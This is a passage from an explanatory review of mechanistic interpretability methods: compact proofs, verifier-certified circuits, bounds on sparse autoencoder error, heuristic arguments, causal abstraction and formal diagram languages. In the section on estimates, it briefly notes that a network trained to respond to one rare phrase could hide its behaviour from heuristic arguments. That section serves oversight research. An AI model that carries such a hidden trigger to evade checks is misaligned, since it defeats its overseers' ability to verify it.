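The bounds also reflect the quality of an explanation. Some of the proofs assume that the head's attention scores follow a single pattern, rising with the size of the number. Where this assumption was closer to the truth, the guarantee tended to be higher, even for proofs of the same length. A wrong explanation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false, because the proof counts everything the explanation misses against the model.

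### Why unexplained noise compounds

The main obstacle to short proofs is noise, the small leftover effects that follow no known pattern. Suppose 10,000 leftover effects each add or subtract 0.01. If their signs are unrelated, their total will usually be around 1. But a proof can't rely on the signs being unrelated, so without further information it has to allow for a total as large as 100.

The problem gets worse when one step feeds into the next. If each of ten layers could at most triple an error, the worst case is an error about 59,000 times larger, even if real errors usually shrink from layer to layer.

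Gross and colleagues encountered this problem in a network with only one layer, where the table of attention scores is a product of four matrices. Approximating the product by its main pattern causes little error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. Multiplying the matrices out avoids this but makes the proof longer.

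They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why noise doesn't build up across a network's layers. If so, even a very good explanation of the main mechanism won't be enough for a short proof about a large model. They also couldn't find a much shorter way to check the copying step, although they understood what it does.

### MLP layers and group operations

The largest-number models have no MLP layers, but researchers have since extended the approach to a network that has one. This network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

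*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), which also proposes axioms for judging such accounts, summarises how the network does this. It represents each number *a* by $\sin(wa)$ and $\cos(wa)$ at five frequencies, where each *w* is a multiple of $2\pi/113$. For every possible answer *c*, it then calculates

$$\sum_{w}\cos\big(w\,(a+b-c)\big)$$

and chooses the answer with the highest total. For 100 + 50 and the answer 37, *a* + *b* − *c* is 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine takes its maximum value of 1.

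Earlier work showed that the MLP layer produces roughly these cosines, but not how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains it as numerical integration, the method of estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. The relevant identity is

$$\int_0^{2\pi}\max\!\Big(0,\cos\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}-\varphi\big)\Big)\cos(2\varphi-wc)\,d\varphi \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

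Each neuron has its own angle $\varphi$ and supplies one rectangle. A proof can then use the rectangles' widths to bound the difference between their total area and the true area, without checking every neuron on every pair of numbers.

Compact proofs can also help to decide between rival explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that studied networks trained on group operations, such as combining two rearrangements of five objects, and proposed mechanisms that can't both be right. Wilson Wu and colleagues pointed out the conflict in 2024, proposed a fuller explanation and turned it into a compact proof. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for about 45% of the networks they trained, whereas the earlier explanations alone gave no useful bound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think compact proofs are promising because they take into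 account many of the qualities of a good explanation.

### Circuits that a verifier has checked

A compact proof usually requires people to understand the network first, but neural network verifiers work without an explanation. These programs try to prove that a network's output meets some condition for every input in a region. They do this by following ranges of values through the network. For example, if *x* lies between 0 and 1, a neuron that computes $\max(0,\,2x-1)$ must output something between 0 and 1. Most verifiers save time by using ranges that are somewhat too wide. Their proofs are still valid, but they can fail to prove a condition that is true.

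In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verifier to find circuits. They define two properties. A circuit *C* is input-robust if its output stays close to that of the whole network *G* for every input *z* in a region *Z*, with the parts outside the circuit fixed at values $\alpha$:

$$\|f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad\text{for all } z\in Z$$

It is patching-robust if it stays close to the network on certain chosen inputs $x_j$, whatever values the outside parts take from inputs in *Z*:

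$$\|f_C(x_j \mid \alpha) - f_G(x_j)\| \le \delta \quad\text{for all } \alpha \text{ that occur on some } z\in Z$$

Suppose a circuit for the network that outputs $h_1+h_2$ leaves out $h_2$ and replaces it with 10. If $h_2$ stays between 9.5 and 10.5 throughout the region, the circuit is input-robust with $\delta = 0.5$. If the region contains even one input where $h_2$ is −40, the error there is 50, and the verifier will not certify the circuit for any $\delta$ below 50. Patching-robustness requires the circuit to work with all replacement values, so there is no need to choose one.

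To check input-robustness, Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, because checking them separately would give too loose a bound on how far their outputs differ. Suppose the network outputs *x* and the circuit outputs *x* − 0.1, with *x* between 0 and 1. Their separate ranges, 0 to 1 and −0.1 to 0.9, would allow a difference of up to 1.1, but a verifier that tracks both from the same *x* can find that the difference is always 0.1. For patching-robustness, the circuit and the network get different inputs, and the network supplies the values for the parts outside the circuit.

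The search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one part at a time, removing it only if the verifier can still certify the circuit. The researchers compared this with an ordinary search that checks only the sample images themselves, and tested how many of the resulting circuits were input-robust.

| Task | Parts in the network | Ordinary circuit (average size) | Ordinary circuits that are robust | Certified circuit (average size) | Average time to certify |
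|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits are robust by construction, and they are only slightly larger than the circuits found by ordinary searches. The ordinary searches took less than half a second, while the certified ones took much longer. Each certified circuit typically covers only three images and small variations of them, so it doesn't explain how the network recognises traffic signs in general.

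Patching-robust circuits can be much larger. For photographs, they took about 90 minutes to find and contained an average of 65.6 of the network's 72 parts (91%), so a diagram of one hardly simplifies the network.

### Verified circuits in language models

Language models are harder to verify, partly because attention multiplies values that both depend on the input. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) tried to find exact circuits in a model about the size of GPT-2 small. A 17-edge circuit for closing quotation marks made the right choice on 511 of 512 new prompts. A circuit for closing brackets got all 512 right, but only by keeping all 144 attention heads.

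Somani then made the model easier to verify by removing the normalisation, replacing an attention head with a short program that selects tokens by fixed rules, and retraining only the matrices that carry information through that head. The resulting circuit has three edges, from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, then to the programmed head and the logits. Somani proved that it chooses correctly between a single and a double quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. The choice also stays the same if every number in the final residual stream changes by up to 0.01.

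The proof covers the rebuilt circuit, not the original model's mechanism. Even in the rebuilt model, the circuit isn't the only way to reach the answer. In an earlier version, Somani replaced two heads with programs. With both removed, the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts. A proof of what a circuit does therefore doesn't show what the rest of the model can do without it.

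In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) verified attention in GPT-2 small itself. They took two first-layer heads from the indirect object circuit that share a label because both attend to the earlier occurrence of a repeated name. For 60 sentences, they tested whether a head's most-attended token provably stays the same when every number in the token embeddings can change by up to 0.0005. This held on all 60 sentences for one head but on only one sentence for the other, a large difference that the shared label doesn't show.

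Even changes two to four times as large as these cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the guarantee doesn't extend to any other sentence. Zhang and colleagues also tested later layers and a larger version of GPT-2, but those results rely on an error estimated from samples plus a safety margin, so they are strong evidence rather than proofs.

### Features under paraphrase

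A guarantee about an attribution graph carries over to the original model only if someone bounds the replacement model's error. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) bounds that error for sparse autoencoders and transcoders, one layer at a time, in five open models.

The researchers first measured how stable the features are when a sentence is reworded but keeps roughly the same meaning. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym, a medium one replaces all the content words before a target word, and for a major one, a language model rewrites the sentence. The researchers compared the 20 most active features at the target word before and after paraphrasing, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features the two lists share by the number of distinct features in the lists combined.

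| Replacement | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

These figures are for the least stable layer. In lists of 20 features, an index of 0.62 means that about 15 stay the same, and 0.05 means that about two do. Neither kind of replacement is consistently more stable.

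However, the researchers got these figures by recording the model's activity on several paraphrases, drawing a box around the results and searching the box for the point with the least overlap. That point may not come from an actual paraphrase. If two paraphrases gave (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box would also contain (0, 1), which might not match any sentence. Real paraphrases probably change the features less.

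To bound the replacement's error, Ladner and Althoff define $\delta$-equivalence. A replacement is $\delta$-equivalent to the original on a set of activity *H* if

$$\max_i\,\big|\,y_i(h)-\hat{y}_i(h)\,\big| \le \delta \quad\text{for every } h\in H$$

*y* is the MLP layer's output for a transcoder, or the activity itself for a sparse autoencoder, and $\hat{y}$ is the replacement's approximation of *y*. The smallest valid $\delta$ is the largest error in any coordinate anywhere in the set, so it accounts for rare large errors that an average reconstruction error can hide.

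Nobody can calculate this smallest $\delta$ exactly for such large layers, but it can be bounded. The largest error found by a search for bad inputs is a lower bound, and a verifier proves an upper bound. In an early layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the median lower and upper bounds were 0.055 and 0.225 for minor paraphrases, and 0.19 and 1.9 for major ones. In GPT-2, the error grew substantially in later layers. The verifier's imprecision can't fully explain this growth, because the errors found by the search grew too.

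Retraining can reduce the error. In layer 6 of GPT-2, the researchers trained the sparse autoencoder to keep its error small across whole sets of activity, which lowered the certified bound by about 90%. The average number of active features also fell from 74 to 14, but the autoencoder reconstructed the unchanged sentences slightly less accurately. On much smaller sets, boxes with a radius of 0.01, retraining instead raised the median bound from about 11 to about 30.

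The verifier can also prove that certain features stay in the top 20. It calculates the lowest and highest value each feature can reach in the box. A feature is safe if fewer than 20 others can reach or exceed its lowest value. Even after retraining, only two or three of the original top 20 were provably safe.

The researchers think GPT-2's own lack of robustness is a reasonable explanation for the low number, so the autoencoder may not be the cause. GPT-2 changed its most likely next token on 21% of the minor paraphrases, and a faithful replacement should show different features when the model's computation changes.

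These guarantees don't yet combine into one for the whole model. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's set from activity recorded there, and did not prove that every input in the first layer's set leads to activity inside the next layer's set. For that, the set at layer 6 of GPT-2 would have to be about five times larger, which would weaken the bounds.

The remaining errors are also too large to rule much out. After retraining, the median certified bound at layer 6 was still about 50. Suppose a later feature measures the activity along a direction of length 1 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. An error of up to $\delta$ in every coordinate can change that measurement by as much as

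$$\delta\sqrt{768} \approx 28\,\delta$$

or about 1,400 when $\delta$ is 50. With so much room for error, the replacement could suggest that a feature is off when it is strongly active in the original. This is the worst case, in which the errors in all 768 coordinates are as large as possible and push in the same direction.

### Estimates instead of proofs

One response to such loose bounds is to stop insisting on certainty. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded Gross and colleagues' work, studies heuristic arguments. These give a best estimate of a quantity, based on an explanation, where a proof would give a guaranteed limit. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea in 2022. They start from the presumption that quantities are independent unless someone points out a connection. For the average of a product, the exact formula is

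$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y] + \text{Cov}(X,Y)$$

where the covariance measures how far *X* and *Y* vary together. A heuristic argument sets the covariance to zero by default, and revises the estimate if an analysis of the network reveals a relationship.

This largely solves the problem of compounding noise. For 10,000 unrelated errors of 0.01, the estimated total is around 1 instead of 100. Researchers then only have to find the important cases where the noise doesn't cancel out, without explaining why it cancels elsewhere. Gross and colleagues, who found the problem, suggest this as a way past it.

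But the estimate can be badly wrong when it misses a connection between errors. A network might have errors that cancel out on almost every input but add up on one rare phrase, perhaps because someone trained it to respond to that phrase. The errors would then total 100 on the input that matters most. A proof would have to allow for this, but a heuristic argument would leave it out unless someone had noticed the pattern. Heuristic arguments are therefore better suited to showing that a behaviour is unlikely than that it is impossible.

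Methods that analyze a model's internals do not always outperform simpler ones. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated how often small transformers produce specific rare tokens. Estimates based on the typical spread of the model's internal activity were better than those from ordinary random sampling, but sampling that targeted inputs likely to produce the token was better still.

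### The largest systems so far

No single result covers both a large model and a wide domain.

| Guarantee | Largest network | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy (Gross and colleagues) | One attention layer, about 8,300 weights | All 16.8 million inputs |
| Circuit matches network (Hadad and colleagues) | Image classifier with 72 filters | Small variations of three images |
| Rebuilt circuit gives the right answer (Somani) | About the size of GPT-2 small | 1,280 listed prompts |
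| Head's main target stays the same (Zhang and colleagues) | First layer of GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | Changes smaller than swapping one token |
| Replacement's maximum error (Ladner and Althoff) | Gemma 2 2B, 2.6 billion parameters, one layer at a time | Boxes around paraphrases of one sentence |

According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026), compact proofs and verified circuit discovery are still limited to small models because both are hard to scale to modern transformers.

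AI systems that write proofs might help, but they don't yet seem to have produced a compact proof about a large trained model. The closest example is *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), which proves theorems about what a single attention layer can compute from a string of 0s and 1s, whatever its weights. A computer checked the theorems in the proof language Lean. One result is that a task needs at least as many heads as its threshold degree, the lowest degree of any polynomial that is positive on the inputs where the answer is yes and negative on the others.

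The reason resembles the argument about the largest of four numbers. Each head's output is a fraction, and multiplying out the denominators of *h* heads leaves a polynomial of degree at most *h*. Deciding whether a string of *n* bits has an odd number of 1s has threshold degree *n*, so a layer of this kind with 12 heads can't do it for 13 bits. The paper presents the result as a first step and doesn't show that it holds for large trained models.

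Ladner and Althoff also used AI tools to write the proofs behind their verification method in Lean. The tools helped show that the method is sound, but an ordinary verifier still computes the bounds on particular models.

Better proof systems could save researchers a lot of work, especially in finding structure that makes worst-case assumptions unnecessary, but they can't shorten a proof if the noise in a network has no structure. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that the theorem matches the network as it runs on a real computer. Somani's proof, for instance, uses exact fractions, while the running model rounds its numbers at every step.

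## Giving diagrams a formal meaning

An electrical schematic has a fixed symbol for each kind of part, an equation for each symbol and a rule for combining the equations. The symbol for a resistor, for example, stands for a part that obeys Ohm's law, $V = IR$, where $V$ is the voltage across the resistor, $I$ is the current through it and $R$ is its resistance. Kirchhoff's laws combine the equations by requiring that the current into any junction equal the current out and that the voltages around any loop sum to zero.

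Suppose a schematic shows a 9-volt battery in series with a 1,000-ohm and a 2,000-ohm resistor. The current is 9/3,000 amps, or 3 milliamps, so the larger resistor has 6 volts across it. With an 8,000-ohm resistor in its place, the current would be 1 milliamp and the voltage 8 volts. Anyone can calculate these values without building the circuit, and a voltmeter can show if the schematic is wrong.

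Most circuit diagrams of neural networks have no equations that give each box's value in terms of the boxes that feed it. A full attribution graph comes close, because the arrows into a feature add up to its input, but only on one prompt. Once researchers merge several features into a box labeled "Texas", the diagram doesn't show how to calculate that box's value from its inputs.

Rousell complains in *A Low-Level Representation for Transformer Computation* that researchers describe circuits with an ad hoc mixture of prose, algebra and stylised graphs, which makes gaps easy to miss. Rousell cites a test of the usual account of induction, in which two attention heads work in sequence. On text chosen to involve a lot of induction, this account explained only 35% of the induction head's improvement to the model's predictions. To explain more, researchers had to add two more heads to the account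 and let the first head attend to the three previous tokens.

### The same problem in biology

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik made a similar complaint about cell biology in a 2002 essay, *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* He imagined biologists studying a radio by removing its parts one at a time, much as interpretability researchers ablate parts of a network. They would give the parts that mattered names such as "Most Important Component". Their diagram would look like the usual drawings of cells, in which arrows have no agreed meaning and no quantities are given, so it would be little help in fixing a radio that was merely out of tune.

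In 2009 an international group published the Systems Biology Graphical Notation, which gives each symbol a fixed meaning. For instance, it uses different arrows for turning one molecule into another and for speeding up a reaction. This largely solved the ambiguity of symbols. But a map in this notation doesn't give reaction rates, so it can't predict how much of each molecule a cell will contain. Researchers put the rates and equations in a separate mathematical model. A correctly drawn map can also show a reaction that never happens, because the notation includes no test of whether a map is true.

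### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction treats a diagram as a small causal model and defines when that model is a correct simplification of a network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this theory into a method for testing hypotheses about trained networks. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to features that share neurons and showed that many existing methods, including ablation and causal scrubbing, are special cases of it.

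Each box is a variable, with a set of possible values and a function $F$ that calculates its value from the other variables. There is an arrow from *Y* to *X* if changing *Y* alone can change *X*. Formally, there must be some setting *z* of the other variables, and two values *y* and *y′* of *Y*, for which

$$F_X(z,\,y) \neq F_X(z,\,y')$$

A missing arrow therefore means that *Y* never directly affects *X* in the simple model. The network may still have connections between the neurons that represent *Y* and those that represent *X*, as long as those connections don't affect the value of *X*.

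To link the diagram to a network, researchers assign each variable its own group of neurons and a function that converts the group's activity into a value of the variable. They ignore any neurons left over. Together, these functions form a map $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the diagram. Another map, $\omega$, pairs interventions on the network with interventions on the diagram. The diagram is true of the network if

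$$\tau(N_i) = M_{\omega(i)} \quad\text{for every intervention } i \text{ that } \omega \text{ covers}$$

$N_i$ is the network's state after intervention *i*, and $M_{\omega(i)}$ is the diagram's state after the matching intervention. Under the definition, researchers get the same result whether they intervene on the network and then translate its state, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the diagram. The definition doesn't cover interventions that have no counterpart in the diagram, which may include changing only half the neurons in a group.

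Geiger and colleagues prove that any such assignment amounts to ignoring some variables, merging others into groups and merging some of their values. Researchers do this informally when they prune an attribution graph, build supernodes and describe a supernode as on or off. These steps don't guarantee a true diagram. For example, if researchers merge two values that have different effects, the simple model can't determine which effect will follow.

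### Swapping activity between inputs

Suppose a network adds three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*. One hypothesis is that it adds *x* and *y* first and then adds *z*. The diagram has arrows from *x* and *y* to a box *S*, which represents their sum, and from *S* and *z* to the output. The researchers also guess which part of the network represents *S*.

Researchers test the guess with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, the source, and copy the activity of that part. They then run the network on another input, the base, and replace the part's activity with the copy. In the 2021 paper's example, the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 5, 6. Making the same swap in the diagram changes *S* from 3 to 9, so the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, the guess passes this test.

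This particular swap is weak evidence, though. If the part represented *y* + *z* instead, the output would be 1 + 11, which is also 12. A source of 4, 6, 9 separates the rival hypotheses:

| What the part represents | Output with source 4, 5, 6 | Output with source 4, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 13 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 16 |
| *x* + *z* | 12 | 15 |
| *x* alone | 9 | 9 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 15 | 19 |

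Three digits have 1,000 combinations, so testing every base with every source takes a million swaps. That is feasible for this network but not for a language model, where researchers test a sample. They report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the diagram give the same output.

In practice, variables seldom have their own neurons. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, two neurons hold two inputs, each 0 or 1, in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees, and the network outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The neurons hold 0.34 and 0.94 when the inputs are 0 and 1, and 0.94 and −0.34 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Copying the first neuron's value from the second case into the first gives neuron values of 0.94 and 0.94. These correspond to inputs of 0.56 and 1.20, which are impossible, and the network outputs 0. Copying the value along the rotated direction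 that represents the first input instead gives inputs of 1 and 1, and the network correctly outputs 1.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to find such directions, called distributed alignment search. It replaces the base activity $h_b$ with

$$h_b + R R^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

where $h_s$ is the source activity and the columns of $R$ are *k* perpendicular directions of length 1. Training adjusts $R$ until the swaps give the outputs that the diagram implies. Since the search tries to make the diagram pass, researchers have to measure its accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

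### Causal abstraction in language models

A large network can't be expected to match a diagram exactly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on large language models as aiming for approximate causal abstraction. Researchers must then choose how to measure error, which interventions to include and how to summarise the results. The choice of summary can greatly affect how accurate a diagram appears. Geiger and colleagues compare the last digit of a sum with the sum of the two last digits. These differ by 10 when there is a carry, which happens for 45% of pairs of digits, and are otherwise equal. The diagram without carrying therefore has an average error of 4.5, a maximum error of 10 and an accuracy of 55%.

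The case study in the 2021 paper used difficult logic problems about pairs of sentences. A version of BERT, an early transformer, answered about 88% correctly, and its activity partly matched a tree-shaped model of the logic. An older type of network answered only 46% correctly and showed no such structure.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, returned to the three-number problem. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly, then searched each layer for the separate numbers, the sum of each pair and the total. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately. By layer 11, only the total was left. In the layers between, none of the pair sums fitted fully. The sum of the first two numbers fitted best, probably because the model has access to the first number but not the third when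 it processes the second.

The diagram in which one box holds the total scored 100% at every layer, but it shows almost nothing about how the model adds, because it passes whether or not the model has added anything yet. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure how many inputs an informative diagram explains, as well as its accuracy. They also combine several simple diagrams, each for different inputs, and use a diagram with no intermediate steps for the remaining inputs. When they require higher accuracy, the informative diagrams explain fewer inputs.

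*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The researchers found that Llama adds 6 to 8, because August is the eighth month, and then converts 14 to February. It does not move six steps around a circle of months, even though it represents the months in a circle.

The swaps suggest that the MLP in layer 18 combines the starting month with the number of months to add. Just before this MLP, swapping the starting month at the last token gave the expected answer more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the accuracy of these swaps fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the answer reached 100%. Only 28 of the MLP's neurons, about 0.2%, do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

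Feucht and colleagues then pasted activity from questions about months into ordinary addition problems. The model gave the expected sum, or the sum plus 100, on more than 60% of swaps, and it never answered with a month. For questions about months that Llama got wrong, the pasted activity still gave the correct sum 63% of the time. On those questions, Llama often went wrong when converting the sum to a month. The features that carry the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10, as in Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of addition, rather than every 12. These results are good evidence for the addition step, although many swaps failed.

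### Axioms for a stepwise explanation

Interchange intervention accuracy compares outputs, so it tests the intermediate boxes only through their effect on the output. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, by Nils Palumbo and colleagues, adds direct tests of the intermediate steps. It treats the network as a sequence of steps and the explanation as a readable program with the same number of steps. Each box is one step of the program, and each arrow passes that step's result to the next.

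Two kinds of function translate between them. After step *i*, $\alpha_i$ converts the network's activity into the program's symbols, and $\gamma_i$ converts symbols back into activity. Let $t_i$ and $h_i$ be step *i* of the network and the program, $T_i$ and $H_i$ their first *i* steps together, and $R_i$ the rest of the network after step *i*. The whole network is $t$. The program is a valid explanation, with error rate $\epsilon$, if each of these equations holds for at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of inputs *x* at every step:

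- Prefix equivalence: after running from the start, the program's state matches the network's translated state, $\alpha_i(T_i(x)) = H_i(\alpha_0(x))$.
- Component equivalence: one step of the program gives the right result when it starts from the network's own previous state, $\alpha_i(T_i(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x)))$.
- Prefix replaceability: replacing everything up to step *i* with the program leaves the network's answer unchanged, $t(x) = R_i(\gamma_i(H_i(\alpha_0(x))))$.
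- Component replaceability: replacing step *i* alone leaves the answer unchanged, $t(x) = R_i(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x)))))$.

The prefix tests are necessary because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the whole program can be wrong on half of all inputs.

Palumbo and colleagues also propose two axioms that they don't yet test. The stronger one requires that a compiler could turn the program into the original network, including its weights. The weaker one requires only that the compiler could produce a network with the same architecture and number of parameters.

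They applied the four testable axioms to a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT. Given a formula such as "(*a* or *b*) and (*b* or not *c*)", the model has to decide whether any choice of true and false values makes it true. Each formula had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the model was right 99.76% of the time.

According to their explanation, the first layer turns the formula into a list of clauses. The second layer checks the 32 possible choices of values, using 34 neurons that each respond to some of them. The model outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active. The researchers' simpler description of the neurons lists the choices that activate each one. Their more complicated description uses decision trees, because some choices lower a neuron's activity.

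| Step | Prefix equivalence error | Component equivalence error | Prefix replaceability error | Component replaceability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the clauses | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Check the choices (trees) | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Check the choices (lists) | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Give the answer (after trees) | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Give the answer (after lists) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

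These figures are upper limits at 95% confidence. The lists reproduce the model's answers better than the trees do but are much worse at predicting which neurons are active, so someone who compared only the answers would choose the less accurate account of the intermediate step.

The errors also depend on the translations. The score for reading clauses is near-perfect only if "*a* or *b*" and "*b* or *a*" count as the same. If order counts, the error rises to about 85%. Ignoring order is reasonable here because the second layer largely ignores it too. It is more questionable to have $\gamma$ set every active neuron to 2 when $\alpha$ counts a neuron as active from 0.5. Without this increase, the replacement changes up to 25% of the answers with the trees and 14% with the lists.

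The basic axioms cover a single chain of steps. Palumbo and colleagues extend them to branching diagrams. But if two branches do the same job, each can hide a mistake in the explanation of the other. Backup heads could cause this in a language model. To catch such a mistake, the researchers would have to replace both branches at once, and they have no efficient way to test every combination.

### Diagrams as syntax

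Sean Tull and colleagues proposed compositional interpretability in 2024, and *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) developed it further. The approach uses category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. In its diagrams, a box is a process with input and output wires, and each wire carries one type of data. At this stage the diagram is only syntax, and its boxes and wires don't have a meaning yet.

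The network supplies the meaning. A map *m* assigns each box a function, such as multiplication by a particular matrix of weights, and has to preserve the way the boxes fit together:

$$m(g \circ f) = m(g)\circ m(f)$$

Here $g\circ f$ means running *f* and then *g*, so the meaning of the whole diagram follows from the meanings of its boxes and how they are arranged.

An interpretation adds explanations that people can understand. It has one map, $I_S$, from boxes to explanations, and another, $I_C$, from functions to explanations. They must agree for every box *f*:

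$$I_S(f) = I_C(m(f))$$

If a researcher labels a box "detects the animal", someone who looked only at the function in that box would have to reach the same explanation. Two boxes with the same function can't have different explanations just because they are in different places.

This rule alone would allow a researcher to label every box "a mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues therefore require that a reader can reconstruct each box's function from its explanation, to within a tolerance $\epsilon$. Exact reconstructions would together give the right output, but small errors within the tolerance can grow from one box to the next and make the output wrong.

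They prefer the diagram with the shortest description among those that pass. Their worked example is a small classifier that takes 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire.

| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 bits |
| Animal and colour parts share some information | 10 | 208 | 1,824 bits |
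| Animal and colour parts are separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 bits |

The separate version has fewer boxes and fewer wires than the shared one, so its description is shorter however many bits each box or wire adds. It is also shorter than the single box, unless each box or wire adds more than about 75 bits. The total leaves out the effort of explaining each box to a person, which Gauderis and colleagues consider subjective. They have not yet applied the method to a trained language model.

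### Tensor diagrams

Tensor diagrams are exact drawings of the algebra. The physicist Roger Penrose introduced the notation in 1971, and *Graphical tensor notation for interpretability* applies it to transformers. Each shape is an array of numbers, and each line coming out of it, called a leg, is one of the array's indices. A vector has one leg and a matrix has two. Joining two legs means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. For example, joining a matrix *A* to a vector *b* gives

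$$y_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,b_j$$

The leg for *j* joins the two shapes and the leg for *i* stays free, so a reader can see that the result is a vector.

The standard notation covers only multiplication and addition, so the post adds bubbles for the nonlinear functions in a neural network. Everything inside a bubble has to be combined before the function is applied, whereas a diagram without bubbles can be combined in any order.

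With a few such additions, one drawing covers all of GPT-2 small. It makes some structural facts easy to see. For instance, when the attention weights are fixed, they are the only array that acts on the leg for token position, so only attention can move information between tokens. The notation can also split a two-layer model without MLPs into ten terms, which show the different ways attention heads in the two layers can combine. The number of terms grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the split helps only if a few terms account for most of the model's output.

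A tensor diagram is true if evaluating it gives the same numbers as the network. But its lines stand for indices shared between arrays, not for the influence of one concept on another. A tensor diagram of GPT-2 would look the same before training, when the weights are random, so it can't explain what the model has learned unless someone also interprets the arrays.

### Programs that compile into transformers

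Researchers can also write the explanation in a programming language designed for transformers. The best known is RASP, which Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced in 2021. Its "select" operation chooses which positions to read from, and "aggregate" averages the values there, much as an attention head does. Other operations work on one position at a time, like an MLP layer.

A short RASP program can calculate the fraction of characters so far that are x. It marks each x with 1 and every other character with 0, selects all positions up to and including the current one, and averages their marks. For the text "axxb", the marks are 0, 1, 1, 0 and the averages are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, converts such programs into the weights of a transformer. In a diagram of the program, each box is an operation and each arrow carries the result of one operation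 to another.

Rousell argues that RASP and Tracr are convenient for writing programs but can't represent realistic model computation. Rousell's own language, TLang, stays closer to the arithmetic of modern transformers and allows features to overlap in superposition. Its basic operations are a single attention head and a single neuron. A neuron that detects two names in a row, for example, calculates

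$$\max(0,\; p + c - 1)$$

where *p* is 1 if the previous token is a name and *c* is 1 if the current token is. The result is 1 if both are names and 0 otherwise.

Rousell used TLang to write idealised versions of the induction and indirect object circuits, compiled them and checked that they work. Writing a circuit this way means filling in details that a drawing can leave out. For example, the usual diagram of the indirect object circuit shows that name movers copy a name, but not how they recognise names.

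A compiled program shows how a transformer could work, so it is only a how-possibly explanation of a trained model. To extract a program from a trained network, researchers usually have to restrict the network first. In 2023, Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen trained modified transformers that software could convert directly into Python programs. Such a program describes the restricted model, and ordinary language models don't have the same restrictions.

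### What the proposals leave open

These proposals all give boxes and arrows a definite meaning, but they leave different choices to the researcher. The last column gives a large example of each, though not necessarily the largest.

| Proposal | What the researcher chooses | Does it allow approximation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal abstraction | The simple model, where to look for its variables and which swaps to test | Yes, usually as accuracy on a sample of swaps | Llama 3.1 8B |
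| Axioms | The program, the division into steps, the translations and what counts as a match | Yes, as an error rate | Two-layer 2-SAT model with about 400,000 weights |
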